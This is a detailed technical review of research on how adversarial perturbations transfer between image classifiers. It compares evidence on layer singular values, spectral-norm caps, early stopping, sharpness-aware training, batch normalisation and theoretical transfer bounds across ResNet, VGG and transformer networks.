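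Across all twelve layers, the correlation between singular value and fooling rate is about 0.4, almost entirely because ResNet50 has smaller singular values and mostly lower fooling rates than the two VGG networks. Since the VGG networks are similar, this is effectively one comparison between architectures.

Khrulkov and Oseledets made the same point about layers, writing that a "higher singular value of the layer does not necessarily indicate higher fooling rate". They still saw some promise in comparing whole networks. They reported that singular values are in general larger in VGG-19 than in VGG-16, and larger in VGG-16 than in ResNet50, which would match the order of the best fooling rates (60%, 52% and 44%). But in all four layers they tabulated for both VGG networks, VGG-16 has the larger value, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. Their statement covers all the layers, so it may still be true,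 but the order of the networks then depends on which layers one compares.

They also suggested penalising these norms during training, preferably in layers near the input, but left the experiment for later. In 2019, Roth and colleagues tested a closely related penalty on the Jacobian of the logits instead of a hidden layer's.

### Why the raw values are hard to compare

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can give a hidden layer almost any singular value without changing the network's behavior. For example, multiplying the weights and biases of the third convolution of block 3 in VGG-16 by 10, and dividing the weights of the next convolution by 10, leaves the network's output for every image exactly the same, because ReLU and max pooling pass the factor of 10 through unchanged. The singular value rises from 6,283 to 62,826, but the singular vector and its fooling rate stay the same.

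Training sets this scale differently in different networks. ResNet50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of activations to a standard spread, while the original VGG networks do not. That may account for much of the gap between values of 16 to 139 in ResNet50 and 785 to 6,283 in the VGG networks. Batch normalisation also makes the norm of an individual layer harder to interpret. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a thesis that includes work on controlling layer norms, describes how the norm of a batch-normalisation layer grows when one caps the norm of the convolution before it. The convolution's norm alone then underestimates the norm of the two layers combined.

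The number of units in a layer also affects the norm, by an amount that depends on q. A block 3 convolution in VGG-16 has 802,816 outputs, twice as many as the pooling layer before it. If every output changed by the same amount, doubling their number would increase the norm by 41% with q = 2 but only 7% with q = 10. The choice of p has a larger effect, because an L∞ limit lets all the pixel values in a unit's receptive field change by the full limit at once. The 59.69 for ResNet50's first convolution is therefore not comparable with the 2.75 that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet's.

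The ratio of the stretch to the typical size of the layer's activations might be more informative, since the rescaling above doesn't change it. The ratio would still leave out the effect of the later layers, because a hidden layer's activations can change a lot in a direction that doesn't affect the network's output.

### Transfer between the three networks

For each network, Khrulkov and Oseledets took the perturbation with the highest fooling rate and added it to the images given to the other two networks. The rates are percentages of the 50,000 images.

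| Tested on | Made on VGG-16 | Made on VGG-19 | Made on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52 | 60 | 39 |
| VGG-19 | 48 | 60 | 38 |
| ResNet50 | 41 | 47 | 44 |

The VGG-19 perturbation was the most effective on every network. It fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, against 52% for VGG-16's own perturbation, and ResNet50 on 47%, against 44%. In the first-order formula for transfer, no perturbation from another network can be more effective than a step along the target's own loss gradient. Another network's perturbation can do better here because each network's own perturbation maximises the change in one of its hidden layers, and that change is only a proxy for error.

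The singular values do not predict which surrogate works best. The VGG-16 perturbation is weaker than the VGG-19 one, although it comes from a layer with a larger singular value (1,166 versus 785). The values are little better at predicting how vulnerable each target is. When each network is attacked with the perturbations built from the other two, the average fooling rate is 49.5% on VGG-16, 44% on ResNet50 and 43% on VGG-19. ResNet50 is thus about as vulnerable to these perturbations as VGG-19, although every one of its tabulated singular values is at least five times smaller.

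The perturbations transfer substantially, so they must point in directions to which all three networks are sensitive. Khrulkov and Oseledets saw edge-like patterns in their perturbations, and edge detectors are common in the early layers of image networks. The structure of convolution is another reason for the shared sensitivity. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) explains that the singular vectors of a linear convolutional layer are Fourier basis functions, which are regular waves of a single spatial frequency. The top singular vectors of two convolutional networks therefore come from much the same set of waves. The paper's experiments on various architectures and datasets found that networks are sensitive to waves of certain frequencies, which accounts for at least some universal perturbations that transfer.

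### The sparse version of 2024

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, extended the method to perturbations that alter only 5% of the pixels. After each round of the power method, they kept the largest entries and set the rest to zero, reducing the number kept until it reached the target. They used 256 images to build each perturbation, another 5,000 to choose the layer and q, and the remaining ImageNet validation images for testing. They tested nine networks, including two vision transformers, ViT and DeiT.

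The search found that q = 1 was best for the sparse attack on all nine networks, whereas Khrulkov and Oseledets had found that fooling rates on VGG-19 rose with q until about 5. With q = 1, every unit's movement counts in proportion to its size, as in the toy case where the winning perturbation disturbed both images. Layers near the input again made the best perturbations, and for both transformers the best layer was the first block.

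Kuvshinova and colleagues tested each perturbation on the other eight networks, giving 72 pairs. The table gives fooling rates in per cent, with averages over the eight other networks in the last two columns.

| Network | Its own sparse perturbation | Its perturbation on the other eight | The other eight's perturbations on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 89.1 | 44.9 | 82.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 37.1 | 53.1 | 24.9 |
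| EfficientNet-B3 | 15.2 | 51.7 | 10.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 85.0 | 65.6 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 94.6 | 50.5 | 88.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 94.8 | 52.5 | 80.5 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 94.4 | 47.1 | 88.3 |
| DeiT | 43.4 | 54.6 | 23.0 |
| ViT | 52.5 | 62.1 | 29.8 |

Transfer depended much more on the target than on the surrogate. The average fooling rate ranged from 10% to 89% across targets but only from 45% to 66% across surrogates. Part of the spread across surrogates arose because each surrogate's average excluded itself as a target, so surrogates that were easy to fool were averaged over harder targets. EfficientNet-B3 resisted almost all the perturbations, including its own, but its perturbation fooled the three ResNets on 66% to 77% of images. Networks that were easily fooled by their own perturbations were generally easily fooled by those of other networks too.

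This pattern would be expected if the target's size factor dominated, but the transfer tables do not include the singular values needed to check this. The targets could also differ in how well they tolerate strong isolated specks, regardless of the direction the specks represent.

Averaged over all 72 pairs, the sparse attack fooled 54% of images and the dense singular-vector attack 22%, but the two attacks had different budgets. The dense attack changed every pixel value by 10/255, giving a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 15. The sparse attack changed pixels by up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a change of 1 in each of 2,500 places has a length of 50. Mao and colleagues found that Euclidean length correlates with success against commercial services, so some of the sparse attack's advantage is probably due to its larger perturbations.

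The dense results vary widely between surrogate-target pairs. ResNet-152's perturbation fooled Inception-v3 on 88% of images, while ResNet-101's fooled it on 11%, although the two surrogates differ mainly in depth. Inception-v3's own dense perturbation fooled it on 28%. Inception-v3 takes larger images than the ResNets, so Kuvshinova and colleagues cropped perturbations or padded them with zeros to fit each target, which adds another source of variation.

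### Capping every layer's norm

No published study appears to have measured layer norms in many trained networks and correlated them with transfer between every pair. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran came closest in *Training Robust Ensembles Requires Rethinking Lipschitz Continuity* (2025), but they set the norms themselves. They trained groups of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and kept the spectral norm of every layer at or below a cap C by trimming larger singular values during training. They then crafted adversarial examples on each network with a 50-step attack and an L∞ limit of 0.04, tested them on the other two, and averaged the results over all ordered pairs and three separately trained groups.

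Lower caps on the operator norms made each network harder to fool with examples crafted on itself, as the theory of Lipschitz constants would suggest. But the transfer rate between the networks rose, both with and without batch normalisation. An argument based only on the size of the norms implies that transfer should have fallen.

The definition of the rate explains part of this, perhaps a large part. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues counted only images that both networks classified correctly and on which the attack had already fooled the surrogate. Suppose an attack on ordinary networks fools the surrogate on 90 of 100 images, and 45 of those also fool the target, for a rate of 50%. If capping reduces these numbers to 40 and 28, the rate rises to 70% even though fewer images fool the target. The images that still fool a capped surrogate may lie near every network's decision boundary.

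Their theoretical argument also leaves the question open. If each network's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, then a perturbation of length ε can widen the average gap between two networks' losses by at most 2Lε. A small L therefore keeps the two losses close together, but it does so by keeping both near their clean values, which is equally consistent with an attack that fails on both networks. They call the bound a possible indicator of higher transfer and rely on the experiment to support the claim. Their explanation is that capping leaves less room for the weights to differ, so separately trained networks end up with more similar decision boundaries.

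A second experiment kept the caps and added a penalty to the training loss for every pair of networks. The penalty applied when the top singular vector of a layer in one network, fed into the corresponding layer of the other, produced an output longer than a chosen threshold. This makes corresponding layers more like the matrices A = diag(3, 1) and B = diag(1, 3), which have equal norms but stretch different inputs most. Transfer between the networks fell by about 20%. When the penalty used random vectors instead of singular vectors, transfer stayed close to its level with caps alone. The comparison holds layer norms roughly fixed and varies which inputs the layers stretch most, so it is good evidence that shared top singular vectors account for some of the transfer.

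Applying the penalty to the first layer alone worked almost as well as applying it to every convolution. Because every network's first layer receives the image itself, the method also reduced transfer between a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and DLA, a network of a different design. Penalising the top 15 singular vectors instead of only the top one improved the transfer rate by less than a percentage point. The paper's theorem on simple convolutions may explain this. The singular vectors of such layers are waves, and a short filter treats waves of neighbouring frequencies similarly, so making two layers respond differently to one wave largely makes them respond differently to the next.

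They also used examples crafted on separately trained ResNet-18s to attack whole ensembles, in which several networks give a joint answer. The table shows the percentage of these examples that the ensemble still classified correctly.

| Training of the ensemble | Three networks | Nine networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| Every layer capped at 1 | 26.4 | 27.5 |
| Capped, with the penalty on shared directions | 32.2 | 45.1 |

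Capping the targets reduced the damage from transferred examples, consistent with the size factor in the first-order formula. But a single capped network already scored 26.2%, and adding eight more barely raised accuracy, presumably because the networks failed on the same images. With the penalty on shared directions, going from three networks to nine raised accuracy by 13 points.

The caps in that table apply to the targets. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024), the first version of the same paper, also varied the surrogate's per-layer cap from 0.8 to 1.5. Examples crafted on capped surrogates fooled the ensembles more often than those crafted on uncapped ones, even though the surrogate's norms do not appear in the first-order formula.

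## The 2023 experiment that capped the surrogate's layer norms

Khrulkov and Oseledets compared layers within trained networks. In *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wang and Farnia (2023) capped the surrogate's layer norms during training and left the target networks unchanged, which makes theirs the most direct test of whether those norms affect transfer. They were motivated by a question about overfitting. A network usually fits its training images much better than new ones, and they suspected that perturbations crafted on an overfitted network would also work less well on other images and networks.

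### A game against the best classifier in a class

Their theory uses the adversarial example game, which Bose and colleagues proposed in 2020. An attacker first commits to an attack δ, a rule that assigns a perturbation to every image x with label y. A defender who knows the rule then picks, from a class F of classifiers, the one with the lowest average loss on the perturbed images. The attack's score is the loss that remains:

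T̂(δ) = min (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ(xᵢ, yᵢ)), yᵢ), over all f in F

Suppose the class contains only two classifiers. One attack causes a loss of 5 on the first and 0.5 on the second, and another causes a loss of 2 on both. Their scores are 0.5 and 2, so the second attack is better in this game. A high score means that the perturbations harm every classifier in the class, which is a strict form of transfer.

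In adversarial training, the same two players move in the opposite order. The defender fixes a classifier, and the attacker then tailors the perturbations to it. Meunier and colleagues showed in 2021 that the game may have no pair of fixed choices that neither player would want to change, so the two orders can lead to different solutions.

The attacker has only n training images but wants a high score on new ones. Let T(δ) be the same score with the average over the training images replaced by the expected value over all images of that kind. Wang and Farnia define the generalisation error of the attack as

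T̂(δ) − T(δ)

If an attack scores 3 on the training images and 2 on new ones, its generalisation error is 1. The defender also fits the classifier to the training images, which lowers the attack's score on them, T̂, and so reduces the error. The error is positive only if the attacker overfits more than the defender does.

### What Theorem 1 bounds

The usual attack within a limit ε can have several equally good solutions, and the theorem needs exactly one attack for each surrogate. Wang and Farnia therefore replace the limit with a price on length. For each image, the attacker maximises

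ℓ(h(x + δ), y) − (λ/2) ‖δ‖²

where h is the surrogate and λ is the price. If the gradient of the surrogate's loss changes by less than λ per unit of distance, there is a single best perturbation:

δ = (1/λ) ∇ℓ(h(x + δ), y)

This is the loss gradient at the perturbed image, divided by λ.

The layer norms determine both how long that gradient can be and how fast it can change. Let P be the product of the spectral norms of all the surrogate's layers, and let S be the sum of the partial products, ‖W₁‖ + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ and so on up to P. For activation functions whose slope and curvature never exceed 1, the loss gradient is at most P long and changes by at most P·S per unit of distance. The theorem requires that λ(1 − τ) ≥ P·S for some τ between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − ω, the generalisation error is at most of the order of

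c √(log(1/ω)/n) + (B + P/λ)(R_V + P·R_W/τ²) · log n · log D / n

Here c is the largest possible loss, B limits the size of the data matrix and D is the largest dimension of any weight matrix. R_V measures the complexity of the class of targets, and R_W measures that of the surrogate. R_W contains S as a factor, so smaller layer norms in the surrogate reduce the bound, which is why Wang and Farnia propose capping them.

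The theorem bounds the gap between an attack's strength on training data and its strength on new data, but a small gap does not make an attack strong. An attack that scores 3 on training images and 2 on new ones is stronger than one that scores 1.5 and 1.3, although its gap is five times as large. Wang and Farnia acknowledge that stronger regularisation lowers the score on the training data. In the extreme case, a surrogate whose weights are all close to zero brings the bound close to its minimum, but its perturbations have almost zero length and so almost no effect.

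The theorem also concerns the best classifier in a whole class rather than any particular pair of surrogate and target. None of its terms measures whether the surrogate's gradient points the same way as a given target's.

The theorem's conditions also rule out most practical attacks. The perturbation's length is at most P/λ, which the smoothness condition keeps below 1/S. With eight layers of norm 1, P is 1 and S is 8, so the theorem covers perturbations shorter than 0.125. With eight layers of norm 2, P is 256 and S is 510, which lowers the limit to about 0.002. In their Euclidean attacks, Wang and Farnia allowed perturbations of 5% of the average length of an image, which is about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image whose values are all 0.5. The theorem also requires activation functions whose slope changes continuously, which excludes ReLU.

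The bound can also be too large to be useful. For a surrogate with eight orthogonal 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrices, all with norm 1, and 25,000 training images, the term P·R_W · log n · log D / n is about 500, before multiplying by the factor for the size of the data. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. The theorem is therefore best read as a reason to try a cap, and the evidence that capping works has to come from the experiments.

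### Rescaling every weight matrix

Wang and Farnia used AlexNet and Inception networks as surrogates and VGG-16 and ResNet-18 as targets. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs. They trained the surrogates on one half of each training set and the targets on the other, so that shared training images could not explain the transfer. They used adversarial training for the surrogates and ordinary training for the targets.

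The cap is a method called spectral normalisation. It replaces each weight matrix W by

W / max(1, ‖W‖/β)

so that no layer has a spectral norm above β. A matrix diag(3, 1) with β = 1 becomes diag(1, 0.33). The trimming that Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues used would give diag(1, 1). The cap matters because it applies during training, where it leads to different weights. Rescaling the layers of a finished ReLU network without bias terms would leave every prediction unchanged.

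The transfer rate is the target's error rate on the perturbed test images, counting only those it classified correctly before the perturbation. Unlike the rate that Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues used, it includes images that failed to fool the surrogate, so a cap cannot raise it simply by reducing the number of images counted.

For AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with a 15-step Euclidean attack, a cap of β = 1 raised the transfer rate to VGG-16 from 10.5% to 16.2% and to ResNet-18 from 8.7% to 13.9%. The reported uncertainties are about one percentage point. The cap raised transfer to VGG-16 in every comparison in the paper's main table, by 2 to 15 points. For that table, Wang and Farnia chose the best β on validation samples.

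The paper's supplement contains the results for each value of β. The table gives transfer rates to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Surrogate and attack | No cap | β = 3 | β = 2 | β = 1.6 | β = 1.3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one step, L2 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 14.7 |
| AlexNet, one step, L∞ | 10.2 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 19.9 |
| AlexNet, 15 steps, L∞ | 44.6 | 42.6 | 40.4 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 47.2 |
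| Inception, one step, L2 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| Inception, 15 steps, L2 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Inception, one step, L∞ | 12.4 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 19.1 |
| Inception, 15 steps, L∞ | 41.9 | 39.8 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 46.6 | 49.7 |

The tightest cap gave the highest transfer in every row. Looser caps did little and sometimes reduced transfer. For AlexNet under the 15-step L∞ attack, only the tightest cap, β = 1, gave higher transfer than no cap. Of the AlexNet attacks, this one had by far the highest transfer rates, and capping the norms affected it least.

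Wang and Farnia also checked two alternative explanations. When they trained the Inception surrogate and the targets on the same images, the cap still raised transfer to VGG-16 under the 15-step Euclidean attack, from 12.9% to 18.3%. They then looked only at test images whose perturbed versions both the capped and the uncapped surrogate classified correctly. On these images, the cap raised AlexNet's transfer rate to VGG-16 from 3.7% to 7.7%.

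In the main table, the SVHN results for the single-step attack are identical for AlexNet and Inception, apart from the uncertainties. Two different networks are very unlikely to agree to three decimals in six entries, so this is probably a copying error, and neither set of rows is reliable. The other SVHN results do not depend on these rows.

### Does the generalisation gap explain the gain?

In the experiments, Wang and Farnia use "generalization error" to mean the difference between the surrogate's accuracy on training images and on test images, which is not the quantity in the theorem. For AlexNet with the 15-step Euclidean attack, this gap fell from 0.545 to 0.342 under the cap. About two thirds of the drop came from training accuracy falling from 99.9% to 86.1%, and the rest came from test accuracy rising from 45.4% to 51.9%. The supplement describes these as accuracies on perturbed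 images.

The 2023 paper concludes that better generalisation in the surrogate leads to more transfer, but its β sweeps only partly support this. Under the single-step L∞ attack, capping AlexNet's layer norms at β = 1.3 raised transfer to VGG-16 from 10.2% to 16.9%, even though AlexNet's generalisation gap widened slightly, from 0.596 to 0.610. In that case the norm predicted transfer better than the gap did.

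Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, disputed the conclusion. They trained surrogates with data augmentation, which alters the training images or labels to help a network generalise. The strongest augmentations gave the smallest generalisation gaps and the worst transfer. One of them, Cutmix, pastes a patch of one training image into another. Adversarial examples made on a ResNet-18 trained with Cutmix fooled a VGG-16 trained the same way 54.6% of the time, compared with 79.5% for examples made on an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. Across their CIFAR-10 surrogates, the correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer rate ranged from −0.26 to 0.29, depending on the target and the perturbation limit.

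A small gap is therefore not sufficient for good transfer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of spectral normalisation to smoothness.

### Opposite signs for surrogate and target

Wang and Farnia found more transfer from surrogates with smaller operator norms. Under the first-order formula for transfer, the surrogate's norm can matter only by changing the direction of the attack step, while a larger norm in the target can make its output easier to change.

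The quantity P·S from the theorem may explain how the surrogate's layer norms affect transfer. It limits how fast the surrogate's gradient can change, and it is 8 for eight layers of norm 1 but 130,560 for eight layers of norm 2. A network with small norms has to be smooth, so its gradient at the image is still a useful direction some distance away. In a network with large norms, the gradient may turn sharply within the permitted distance. Those turns are probably specific to that network, so an attack that follows them raises the surrogate's loss but not the target's.

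The length of the perturbation might also explain part of the increase in transfer. The attack's 15 steps add up to 1.5 times the limit, so an attack that keeps changing direction may end with a perturbation well below the limit. But the cap also raised transfer for single-step attacks, which always use the full limit, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues observed with ResNet-18 that capping the surrogate's layer norms helps an attacker, while capping the target's can help a defender. Because these effects on transfer have opposite signs, one cannot predict transfer by adding or multiplying the two networks' norms.

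More recent work gives a more complicated result for targets. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, changed the training settings of the target and attacked it with examples crafted on ten surrogates trained with default settings, limiting the perturbation to 8/255. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column is for an attack that uses no surrogate and sends up to 500 queries to the target.

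| Learning rate of the target | Unaltered images | Transferred examples | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |

Lower learning rates tend to produce less smooth networks. These less smooth targets were easier to fool by querying but resisted transferred examples much better, although the size argument alone predicts that they should be easier to fool with any attack. Zimmer and Karame's explanation is that the gradients of less smooth targets align less with those of the surrogates. Their formal bound does not establish this on its own, because its term for the target's curvature raises the bound as the target becomes less smooth. The argument therefore relies on alignment falling at the same time.

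Zimmer and Karame varied the learning rate, not the layer norms, and their slowly trained networks also lost up to 12 points of ordinary accuracy. Their result is therefore compatible with the gains that Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues obtained by capping the targets' layer norms directly. It does mean that making a target more sensitive can reduce transfer if the change also turns the target's gradient away from the surrogate's.

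### Early stopping without a cap

Wang and Farnia obtained similar or larger gains without a cap by ending the surrogate's training early. They set aside 30% of the test images for validation and stopped training when accuracy on those images was highest. With the 15-step Euclidean attack on CIFAR-10, transfer to VGG-16 rose from 12.7% to 19.8% for Inception and from 9.8% to 15.4% for AlexNet.

A further experiment compared the two methods on Inception surrogates, including some that had not been adversarially trained. The table gives transfer rates to VGG-16 for the 15-step attack, in per cent.

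| Inception surrogate | Neither method | Spectral normalisation | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 10.6 | 15.1 | 19.8 |
| Ordinarily trained | 2.4 | 6.2 | 11.3 |

Early stopping beat the cap for both kinds of surrogate. The layer norms may still have played a role, because weights often grow during training and a network stopped early could have smaller norms, but Wang and Farnia do not report the norms of the early-stopped networks. The generalisation gap again did not reliably predict the size of the gain. For AlexNet, early stopping reduced the gap by 0.52 and the cap reduced it by 0.20, yet each raised transfer to VGG-16 by a little under 6 points.

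In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) studied the course of training to find the cause of the early-stopping effect. They trained ordinary ResNet-50 surrogates and used them to attack ten target models, with perturbations limited to an L∞ norm of 4/255. Stopping at the best epoch raised the average success rate from 56.1% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.8% to 20.0% on ImageNet.

They trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100. For every target, transfer was highest between epochs 51 and 55, immediately after the first reduction. They then trained five more surrogates with a single reduction at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak moved with the reduction, though it was smaller when the reduction came at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking.

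They also measured the sharpness of the loss, meaning how steeply it rises when the network's weights change slightly. Sharpness dropped abruptly when the learning rate fell and then slowly increased as training continued, while transfer declined. Their explanation is that training first bounces between the walls of a valley in the loss landscape, moves down into it when the learning rate falls, and eventually settles in a narrow hole, where the network has learned something too specific to make a good surrogate.

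To test this, they trained surrogates with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. With an unusually large neighbourhood, the success rate reached 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 48.8% on ImageNet, far above the rates with early stopping. The same setting lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images from 69.8% with ordinary training to 67.9%, so better generalisation cannot explain the gain. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's accuracy on unaltered images also rose at the end of training while its adversarial examples transferred less well.

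One difference between the two early-stopping experiments that may matter is that Wang and Farnia's main surrogates went through adversarial training. Accuracy on perturbed test images often declines late in such training, and stopping early raised it for Inception on CIFAR-10 from 45.3% to 51.8%. Generalisation and transfer improved together in these networks, so the experiment cannot show which of their other changes caused the gain. Wang and Farnia note that their kind of bound cannot directly capture how generalisation interacts with optimisation.

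Gubri and colleagues also found that increasing weight decay beyond the value used for the targets reduced transfer. Weight decay shrinks weights, but batch normalisation in a standard ResNet-50 cancels any change in the scale of the convolution weights, so this result is weak evidence against the idea that smaller norms make better surrogates.

A flat loss in weight space also means only that the loss changes little with the weights, whereas the layer norms limit how sharply it changes with the image. Zhang and colleagues found that regularising the weights makes the loss smoother in the input, but only slightly and inconsistently. Gubri and colleagues' explanation of early stopping therefore need not involve the layer norms.

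### Penalties on the loss and networks without batch normalisation

A layer cap limits the network over all inputs, whereas Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *LRS*, regularised the surrogate only around its training images. They continued training an already trained network for ten epochs with an added penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the input, the loss's curvature, or both.

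The experiment used adversarial examples crafted on a DenseNet for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with a limit of 8/255. The table gives the examples' average success rate against five other networks for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. The Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in output per unit of perturbation that an attack found near each test image, averaged over the images.

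| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 transfer (%) | Lipschitz estimate | ImageNet transfer (%) | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8 | 5.53 | 27.7 | 976.59 |
| Gradient penalty | 58.9 | 0.79 | 64.5 | 57.62 |
| Curvature penalty | 64.2 | 0.67 | 67.6 | 53.21 |
| Both penalties | 68.9 | 0.59 | 69.9 | 49.64 |

On both datasets, the lower the Lipschitz estimate, the higher the transfer rate. Wang and Farnia found a relationship in the same direction, but the gains here are much larger, although the networks, attacks and limits differ. The estimate measures local sensitivity, which a layer norm only bounds, so the result does not show that layer norms would predict transfer equally well. The curvature penalty also worked better than the gradient penalty, as one would expect if smoothness is what matters.

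Wu and colleagues argue instead that an example strong enough to fool a robust surrogate will also fool less robust targets. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations, because the penalties made the surrogates both smoother and harder to fool.

Removing batch normalisation also improves surrogates. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, used an iterative attack to compare ImageNet networks trained with and without it. For examples from a ResNet-50, the average success rate on the five targets of other architectures was 69.1% with batch normalisation and 88.7% without it. For a VGG-19 surrogate, removing batch normalisation raised the average success rate from 41.6% to 57.8%.

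The ResNet-50 without batch normalisation classified 71.6% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.5% for the one with it, so this is another case where the better surrogate generalises worse. Benz and colleagues also measured the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a slightly noisy copy of it. The cosine was higher without batch normalisation, so the gradient was more stable. That fits the smoothness explanation, but they did not compare the networks' operator norms.

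Benz and colleagues' own explanation is that batch normalisation makes a network depend more on non-robust features, and that robust features transfer better. Robust features are those that remain predictive when an attacker perturbs the image. Benz and colleagues explain early stopping in the same way, because they found that networks mainly learn robust features first.

Gubri and colleagues tested that account of early stopping by training surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. Transfer peaked at about the same epochs for both and then declined. If the loss of robust features caused the decline, the surrogate trained on non-robust features should have kept improving. This is good evidence against the explanation for early stopping, but the explanation might still hold for batch normalisation.

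### Newer architectures

The networks in Wang and Farnia's experiment date from 2012 to 2015. Work from 2025 uses somewhat newer convolutional networks. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues capped mainly ResNets, and Zimmer and Karame tested ResNets and MobileNetV2. No published experiment appears to have capped the layer norms of a vision transformer and measured how well its adversarial examples transfer. The method would need some adaptation for transformers. An attention layer multiplies activations by one another, so capping its weight matrices does not by itself limit how much the layer can stretch a perturbation.

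The closest evidence comes from two transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-S, that Gubri and colleagues included among their ten ImageNet targets. Transfer from the ResNet-50 to the eight convolutional targets declined late in training, while transfer to the two transformers stayed low and flat, so stopping the surrogate's training early did not improve transfer to them.

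## The theorems on gradient alignment and smoothness

The main alternatives to layer norms as predictors of transfer are gradient alignment and smoothness. Researchers have also proposed the flatness of the loss around the adversarial example, the difference between the attacker's networks and the target networks, and the similarity between two networks' Jacobians.

In *TRS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) proved a lower and an upper bound on the probability of transfer. They count an image as transferring if both networks classify the original correctly and misclassify the perturbed version. Their rate is a fraction of all images, so it falls when the attack fools the surrogate less often, while the rate that Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues used can rise.

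### The lower bound

For an untargeted attack, the probability of transfer is at least

1 − α − η_s − η_t − [ε(1 + α) − a(1 − α)] / (ε − b) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − b)] · √(2 − 2m)

The symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the largest Euclidean length the perturbation may have.
- α is the largest share of images on which the attack fails against the surrogate.
- η_s and η_t are the error rates of the surrogate and the target on unaltered images.
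- m is the smallest cosine between the two loss gradients, over all inputs and labels.
- a is the least distance that a perturbation must cover along the surrogate's gradient to fool the surrogate on any image.
- b is a distance along the target's gradient that is enough to fool the target on every image.

The guarantee depends on smoothness through a and b. Yang and colleagues assume that moving the input by one unit changes either network's loss gradient by at most β. By Taylor expansion, the loss of an image perturbed by δ is then the original loss plus δ · g, where g is the loss gradient, with an error of at most βε²/2. A classifier misclassifies an image when its loss for the right label exceeds its loss for some wrong one. Subtracting βε²/2 from the rise in loss needed for misclassification and dividing by the length of the surrogate's gradient gives a. Adding βε²/2 instead and dividing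 by the length of the target's gradient gives b. A larger β therefore lowers a and raises b, and both changes weaken the guarantee.

If the angle between the two gradients is θ, the unit vectors along them differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2cos θ). A perturbation of length ε that moves the input a distance a along one gradient therefore moves it at least a − ε√(2 − 2cos θ) along the other. If this is at least b, the target fails too.

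Suppose that ε is 1, a is 0.9 and b is 0.3. If the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.95, the perturbation covers at least 0.58 along the target's gradient, which exceeds b, so the attack fools the target. If the cosine is 0.8, the guaranteed distance is only 0.27, and the attack may fail on the target.

Yang and colleagues convert this into a probability with Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be large, given its average. This step weakens the guarantee considerably. If the cosine is 0.95, the attack always fools the surrogate, and there are no errors on unaltered images, the theorem guarantees transfer on only 41% of images, although the distances above already guarantee it on all of them. With a cosine of 0.8, the bound is negative.

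The bound can be positive only if m exceeds 0.5, unless, on every image, the attack makes the target more confident in a wrong answer than it was in the right one. Real networks fall far short of 0.5. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang et al.) reports an average cosine of 0.141 between an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and the smallest cosine can be no higher. Yet adversarial examples from such a ResNet-18 fooled the VGG-16 71.4% of the time under a perturbation limit of 8/255. The theorem is useful for judging whether each quantity tends to raise or lower transfer, but not for estimating the transfer rate.

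### The upper bound

The upper bound on the probability of transfer is

(ξ_s + ξ_t) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + M)/2)) − βε²]

Here ξ_s and ξ_t are the two networks' average losses on unaltered images, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss either network assigns to a wrong label on those images. B is the largest norm of either network's loss gradient, and M is the largest cosine between the two gradients. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive, so it covers only small perturbations.

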